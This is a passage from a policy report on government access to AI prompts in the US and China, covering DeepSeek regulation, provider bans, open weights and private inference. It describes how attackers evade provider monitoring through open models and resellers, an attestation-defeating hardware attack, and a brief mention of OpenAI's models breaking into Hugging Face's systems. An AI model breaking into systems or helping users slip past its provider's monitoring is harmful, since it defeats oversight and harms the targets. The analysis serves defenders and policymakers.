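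Stored prompts raise an easier legal question than hidden devices, because the provider already has the prompts. Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security need data for a criminal or national security investigation. A provider that stores readable chats on Chinese servers would have little basis to refuse, even on the narrowest reading of the intelligence law.

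### The 2023 rules for AI services

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These are the articles that matter most for surveillance and exclusion:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 4 | Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image |
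| 11 | Providers must keep users' inputs confidential, and may not illegally keep or share records that identify them |
| 14 | Providers must stop illegal content and report it; they must also act against users who break the law, keep the records and report them |
| 17 | Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms |
| 19 | Providers must give inspectors technical help and data |
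| 20 | The internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules |
| 22 | A company that offers a model through an API counts as a provider |

Article 14 makes misuse monitoring a legal duty and requires Chinese providers to report any illegal use they discover, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to call the police. Because Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, a user who asks for help with a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence could lose their account and have the conversation preserved for the authorities.

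Article 11 forbids only illegal disclosure. It would stop a provider from selling users' chats to an advertiser without permission, for example, but it does not block a demand made under the security laws.

An April 2023 draft of the measures required real names, but the final text does not. Separate rules on AI-generated media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users through a phone number, an identity document or a similar method. Chinese phone companies register each number to an identified person, so the police can find an account's owner from the phone number alone. Identifying an American user may take one subpoena to OpenAI and another to an internet company.

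Registration has not stopped companies from releasing products. Hogue-Spears notes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Baidu launched its Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect, and that 346 services had filed by April 2025. He calls the process intrusive but says companies can plan for it because the requirements are public. OpenAI had no such published requirements when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

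### Evidence of state access in practice

The best-documented case of a provider's records helping to imprison a Chinese writer is that of the journalist Shi Tao. In 2004 he used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the Chinese government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave Chinese investigators his account information, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case shows that the state uses such records against critics, and that Yahoo's foreign parent company did not protect him.

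Evidence about chatbots is much thinner. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind a popular chatbot, was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus. The official published no evidence, and the United States was then trying to slow Chinese AI companies. No order for a foreign user's DeepSeek chats has become public, but secrecy rules would hide one, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

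### DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025. The company's privacy policy at the time said it collected prompts, uploaded files, chat histories, IP addresses and the rhythm of users' typing, and stored them on servers in China. That month the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including readable chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz alerted the company, but until then any country's intelligence service could have copied the chats without a legal order.

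Italy's data protection authority was the first to act, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

South Korea's regulator learned more because DeepSeek cooperated. The company suspended new downloads there in February. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had sent the content of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve its service and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The regulator told DeepSeek to have those prompts deleted, and downloads resumed at the end of the month.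 The regulator found that the transfer between companies was unlawful, but did not find that the Chinese government had read the prompts.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked Apple and Google to consider removing the DeepSeek app from their German stores. She said the company had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's, given the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access. Like the European judges who struck down data agreements with the United States over Section 702, she relied on what the law allowed the state to do, without needing proof that it had read anyone's messages.

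Other governments protected only their own information. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked it. These bans are easier to enforce than a national ban because an agency controls its employees' computers. They don't protect personal information that private citizens have already given DeepSeek, such as details of an illness.

DeepSeek also released the weights of R1, the model behind its sudden popularity, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds. A hospital that uses R1 through Microsoft sends its prompts to Microsoft, so Chinese investigators can't obtain them by ordering DeepSeek to hand over its data. American investigators can still seek them from Microsoft.

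DeepSeek's training leads R1 to avoid or distort some subjects that are sensitive in China, even when the model runs on an American server. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained a version to answer questions about them. Customers therefore need to consider the origin of the weights if they are worried about censorship, and the location and ownership of the server if they are worried about surveillance. Regulators' orders against DeepSeek's app address only surveillance.

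### Chinese officials who used ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there reach it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Some of these users appear to have worked on state surveillance, and OpenAI has described several cases after banning the accounts.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported on users who had asked ChatGPT to correct the code and write the sales material for a monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for talk of protests about Chinese politics and human rights, and sent reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not confirm that any embassy had received one. The tool seems to have run on other models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the users' accounts would not have shut it down.

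In a report that October, OpenAI described another user, apparently connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would have compared travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs and other people the police considered dangerous. China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system. A different user asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government.

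A case made public in February 2026 involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what he called "cyber special operations" against critics abroad. According to the reports, hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts. In one operation, they posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that his public statements had broken the law. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the descriptions to real activity online, which makes this much stronger evidence than a sales pitch. The user had also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but a later progress report suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

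This user got some clerical help from ChatGPT, but he carelessly revealed a secret campaign to OpenAI in detail. OpenAI can't see what a police department does with a model run on the department's own computers, so these cases can't show how common such work is or what the more competent agencies do. Readers also have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about who the users were, because it has not published the full conversations.

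### Keeping Chinese customers out

In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it did not support, including China. Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu quickly offered to help affected customers switch to their models. Microsoft said its own service still offered OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers from data centres outside China.

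Anthropic went further in September 2025 by banning any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operated. It had already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic argued that such firms could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, the same concern that regulators had about DeepSeek. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

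No law required either company to adopt these bans. Their main weakness is that users can get around them through intermediaries. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American models are popular with Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through overseas proxies. A proxy operator opens accounts in a permitted country and resells the access, so the American provider sees the operator's account and not the customer's.

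In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. It said that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals as thieves, but it was also admitting that its own ban had failed on a large scale. China's commerce ministry later rejected a similar American accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

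Proxies also make surveillance easier. The operator can read and store every prompt it passes on, and if it has staff or servers in China, Chinese police can demand those prompts. A Chinese engineer who uses a proxy to reach Claude may expose the same question to the proxy operator, Anthropic, and both the Chinese and American governments.

Chinese authorities had tolerated the proxies, but by July 2026 they were telling users to remove Anthropic's models. MacCarthy says they cited security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The worry about American monitoring is reasonable even if the claim about flaws is weak, because American agencies can order a provider to hand over a foreigner's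 prompts.

### Beijing's controls on its own models

China has also considered keeping its best models from foreigners. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Some of the talks concerned the companies' unreleased models.

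The milder proposal that followed on 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The banned group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state media outlet Global Times. The main targets are in the title of a DIGITIMES report, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

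China's commerce ministry said that restricted technology counts as exported when it moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website or app would not be exporting it. Installing that model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Open-weight releases would also get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

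This is almost the reverse of the American position in June, when the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 as an export even though the weights never left Anthropic's control. Under the Chinese draft, a bank in Jakarta could keep sending questions to a restricted model in China without anyone needing a licence. The developer would need permission to give the bank a private copy of a restricted model that it had not released openly. The draft therefore makes it easier to export a service that the Chinese company can monitor and switch off than a copy that it can't. The automatic licences for open-weight releases counter this by letting developers export copies too, as long as Beijing keeps granting them.

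The government invited public comments on the draft until 15 November, with final rules to follow. Developers had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

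The API exemption means only that a provider needs no export licence, so it doesn't guarantee foreign customers access. Officials could still ask the provider to stop serving them, as they discussed in the summer. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. Hogue-Spears expects that if a Chinese company builds a model as dangerous as Mythos 5, officials will prefer monitored APIs with real-name registration to downloadable weights. That would give officials more power to read foreigners' prompts and cut off their access.

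### Courts, disclosure and refusal

American providers can challenge a government demand in court before they comply. Microsoft fought a demand for one suspect's email for years, and providers can ask a judge to review even a secret Section 702 directive. China's intelligence law provides only for complaints to the authorities. A Chinese company could try to sue, but the Communist Party supervises both the courts and the security services, so a judge who ruled against state security would be defying the Party's leadership.

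OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, but DeepSeek is not known to do so. Foreign users therefore can't tell how many DeepSeek chats, if any, the Chinese state has requested.

The two countries differ most when a company wants to refuse its government in public. The Trump administration punished Anthropic after it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but a judge could strike down some of the punishment. Anthropic sued the government, won in one court and went on selling Claude. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market debut of his payments company, Ant, which would have been the largest in history. That dispute was not about handing over data, but a Chinese executive thinking of defying the security services would remember it.

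American checks work less well when the government acts quickly or informally, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems, including a Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang and licence plate readers in the United States. It found weak safeguards under both democratic and autocratic governments, and that centralised systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight. The study covered only systems with enough public documentation, and none was a chatbot, so it can't show whether China or the United States has greater access to prompts. But the findings suggest that an American agency with direct access to a provider's logs could also escape the courts' attention.

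## Open weights, local hosting and private inference as ways out of reach

Users who distrust both the American and Chinese governments can run a model on their own machines, use a data centre under their own country's control, or send prompts to a server designed so that its owner cannot read them. The table compares these options for a European company worried about the American government.

| Arrangement | Can Washington get readable prompts from a supplier? | Can it cut the company off? | Main drawback |
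|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the company's own machines | No, because no supplier has them | It cannot recall the copy | Expensive hardware and an older model |
| Open-weight model at a hosting company | Yes, if the host is under American jurisdiction | It can stop an American host, but others can offer the same model | The host can read the prompts |
| Closed American model in a European data centre | Yes | Yes | Little protection |
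| Private inference on an American company's servers | Not if the design works as promised | Yes | Few services offer it, and nobody can review suspicious chats |

### Running a downloaded model

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or any government later decides, but it stops improving. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability.

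On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterward. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and matched Fable 5's score on this index. Kimi's score was higher, so less than five months after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, anyone could download a model that outscored it.

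Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the strongest open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Barry's employer, the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in the summer that an earlier GLM model trailed by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for older open models. Both hacking estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may now be smaller.

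British and American government testers had examined the previous Kimi model, K3, in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

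A law firm that drafts contracts would hardly notice a three-month gap. The gap matters much more to people who defend computer systems, because attackers may be using a newer model than the one the defenders have downloaded.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle for most users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, and they would draw about 100 kilowatts. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from K3.1 Pro on its own servers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company would have to generate about 250 billion tokens before those fees matched the price of the chips. Much smaller open models run on a good laptop, but they are much less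 capable.

Most users of the largest open models will therefore rent them from a hosting company, which can read their prompts and receive orders from its government. Renting still protects them from exclusion because many companies can host the same model. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July, three days after unveiling K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away.

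Governments can also restrict open models. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones. A trade group writing for 179 founders and companies asked the administration to distinguish between services operated by companies in hostile countries and published models that Americans run themselves. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies defended open weights in a separate statement, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position. A ban could not disable existing copies, but it could stop American companies from using or hosting them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep their own copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them, since a government can close a download site as easily as an API.

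### Whose data centre?

When an American company stores a customer's prompts in Frankfurt, the CLOUD Act still lets American courts demand them. Hosting abroad doesn't prevent a shutdown either. In June 2026, customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever the servers were.

If a German company owns the data centre, employs the staff and runs an open-weight model there, the US government has no American provider to give orders to. It could still threaten the German company with sanctions, as it threatened SWIFT, or demand data from the company if it does enough business in the United States. It could also block sales of new chips, but those already installed would keep working, so the data centre would become outdated only gradually.

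A government could also ask an American developer to install a closed model in a data centre that the government controls. Anthropic told a court that it could not shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and an ally with a similar installation would be equally safe from a sudden cut-off. But the US government could refuse to let the developer deliver the model or its next version.

Most national AI programmes began before the June order, so they were not a response to it. The EU had planned four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, under consortia led by European companies. In November 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The gigafactories would give Europe computing power that no American company could switch off. However, the chips would be imported,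 and European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Britain published a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan in June 2026, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British companies is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about five megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's spending will let it run and test models under its own control, but not match the best American ones.

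Countries that build data centres at home often replace one form of dependence on the United States with another. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and agreed with Washington on a huge data centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Those conditions give Washington leverage over the campus even though it is in the UAE.

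### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that almost no country can afford to keep training models as good as the leading ones. They recommend combining several cheaper protections. A country could run open or licensed models for its government and essential services, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a programme to test models and train specialists would cost tens of millions a year. Small countries could share data centres. They also warn governments not to neglect ordinary computer security, since most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses.

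They suggest that individual organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, keep a downloaded model as a fallback, and have staff regularly practise switching to it. On 5 June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic, the White House similarly told US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their operations.

An organisation with confidential data would do better to run Chinese open-weight models in Europe than to use a Chinese service, which would expose its prompts to a second government.

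The rest of the strategy is diplomatic. Allies would ask Washington to publish its criteria for restrictions, warn them in advance and exempt their defenders. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will keep its best models for itself and offer allies versions that arrive later or do less, with the closest allies negotiating better terms. It proposes that allies accept security standards and limits on sharing in return for protection against sudden withdrawal. In June, such an agreement would have helped foreign members of Project Glasswing, who waited longer than American members to regain access to Mythos 5. But an administration that believed it faced an emergency could still break the agreement and negotiate afterwards.

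### Two precedents

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Russia, China and Europe built or revived their own systems at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though Europe had been allied with the United States for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that allies will duplicate a technology if they cannot trust assurances about access to it.

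The comparison supports their point about motive better than it predicts what allies can build. A country that wanted its own model would have to keep paying to replace it, because models fall behind within months, while a navigation system that works well today will still be useful in ten years. A one-gigawatt AI data centre also costs nearly $40 billion by their estimate, perhaps as much as one or more of the satellite systems.

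Their other precedent is encryption. In the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. Programmers abroad learned the methods from academic papers and open-source software, and the US government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. Open weights spread in much the same way because anyone can copy the files.

Export controls on AI may last longer than those on encryption did, because encryption software could run on an ordinary computer, while the largest open models need dozens of specialised chips whose export the United States already restricts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even controls that eventually fail can hurt a country by leaving it without the best models for months while attackers improve.

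### How private inference works

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The provider ordinarily needs to read the prompt to do this, so even with encryption in transit and promises to delete data, the user still relies on the provider's honesty. Private inference uses secure hardware to let the user's device check what software a server is running before sending it anything.

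Apple built such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It works roughly as follows.

1. **Apple publishes the server software.** Willison (2024) quotes its promise to release every production version for researchers to inspect and to record each one in a public log. The log's design makes later changes detectable.
2. **The server identifies its software.** When it starts, secure hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key. This process is called remote attestation.
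3. **The phone checks the signature and the log.** If the fingerprint does not match a published version, the phone refuses to send the request.
4. **The phone encrypts the request** so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. It also sends a credential that shows the user may use the service without revealing who the user is, a step that Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, calls anonymous authorization.
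5. **The server answers and discards the data.** Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody but the user can see the data, "not even Apple staff", and that the server keeps none of it in logs.

Apple says it also left out the tools engineers normally use to log in to a server remotely and examine it (quoted in Gruber, 2024). Another requirement, which Apple calls non-targetability, is meant to stop an attacker from directing one person's requests to a compromised server. An official who wanted a particular user's prompts would then have to break into much of the system.

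Google's Private AI Compute follows the same principle. Its ordinary processors use AMD hardware that encrypts memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The model runs on Google's own AI chips. Google says in its technical brief that these servers check each other before exchanging data and that administrators cannot access what they are processing. Its modest first uses included suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*.

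Apple has since extended its system to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the privacy requirements are unchanged but the hardware now includes Nvidia and Intel chips and a Google security chip. Apple's users therefore rely on more companies than before.

### What users still have to trust

Attestation proves which software a server is running, but not that the software is safe. Someone has to inspect it for mistakes and hidden logging, and few users can. Apple lets outside researchers do this. An outside auditor reviewed Google's initial design, but that review does not cover later changes.

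Users also have to trust the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from secure Intel and AMD systems by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. With some of those keys, an attacker could make an unsafe machine pass attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which keeps out most criminals but not necessarily the data centre's owner or a government that can give the owner orders. Google says it has hardened its servers against physical attempts to extract data.

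A government could also order Apple to change the software. If Apple added logging to its servers, the new version would have to appear in the public log before phones would accept it, and researchers might notice. Secret compliance is therefore much harder for Apple than for an ordinary provider. But Apple writes the phone's software too, so it could in principle make phones send a copy of each prompt elsewhere before encryption. Britain's dispute with Apple over encrypted backups will help show whether a government can demand such changes.

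*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that the promise to keep nothing can hold when a server only answers requests, but not if the provider trains models on users' data, because training retains information from it.

Private inference does not protect against a shutdown order. The company still owns the servers and can turn them off or stop issuing the credentials that phones need. If the Commerce Department sent Apple a letter like the one Anthropic received, Apple could comply without reading any prompts. Anonymity might even make the shutdown broader, because servers that can't identify users can't exclude only foreigners. Apple would have to check nationality before issuing credentials, or cut everyone off as Anthropic did.

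### Misuse that no provider sees

These protections also help criminals. Anthropic could not have traced the 2025 spying campaign if the hackers had used a downloaded model. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

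In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described automated hacking tools that criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (reported in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The tools work quickly and can search exhaustively for weaknesses at little cost.

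The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. The difference matters because resold access still passes through a provider, which can look for suspicious patterns and close the reseller's account. Attackers may choose open models because they are cheap, whether or not they fear monitoring. The agency added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect for now, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them.

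The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the flaws and write working attacks. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

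Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger in the near term, because a hospital still has to test and install a fix after an AI model finds the problem.

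If open models trail hosted ones in hacking ability by about half a year, monitoring hosted models gives defenders roughly that long to prepare before similar abilities become available without monitoring. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. It is a weaker reason to record everything people ask hosted models, because an attacker who can manage with a slightly older model can avoid those records.

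### Filters inside a sealed system

Private inference can keep some safeguards. A model can refuse a request on a sealed server as it can on an ordinary one, and a classifier can check the prompt there without showing it to anyone. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes its privacy protections as an addition to the company's existing AI safeguards. Attestation could let a regulator confirm that the classifier was running, without access to any conversation.

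Such a filter would have difficulty detecting misuse that shows up only across many requests or accounts. To detect it, the system would have to store some information about past requests, which conflicts with Apple's rule against retaining anything. As a compromise, the system could keep that information sealed and release only an alert, as OpenAI has proposed for business customers. The provider could then suspend an account without reading its prompts, but only if the system could link the alert to an account, which Apple's anonymous credentials are designed to prevent.

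False alarms would be harder to correct in a fully sealed system. OpenAI's reviewers can read a flagged conversation and see that a novelist is writing a murder scene, but nobody could read a sealed conversation unless the user agreed to share it. The provider would also learn less about how people get past its filters. Sealed filters therefore suit clear cases, such as a request for working attack code, better than judgements about whether someone is planning violence. They can't control the use of downloaded models, because whoever runs the software can remove the filter.
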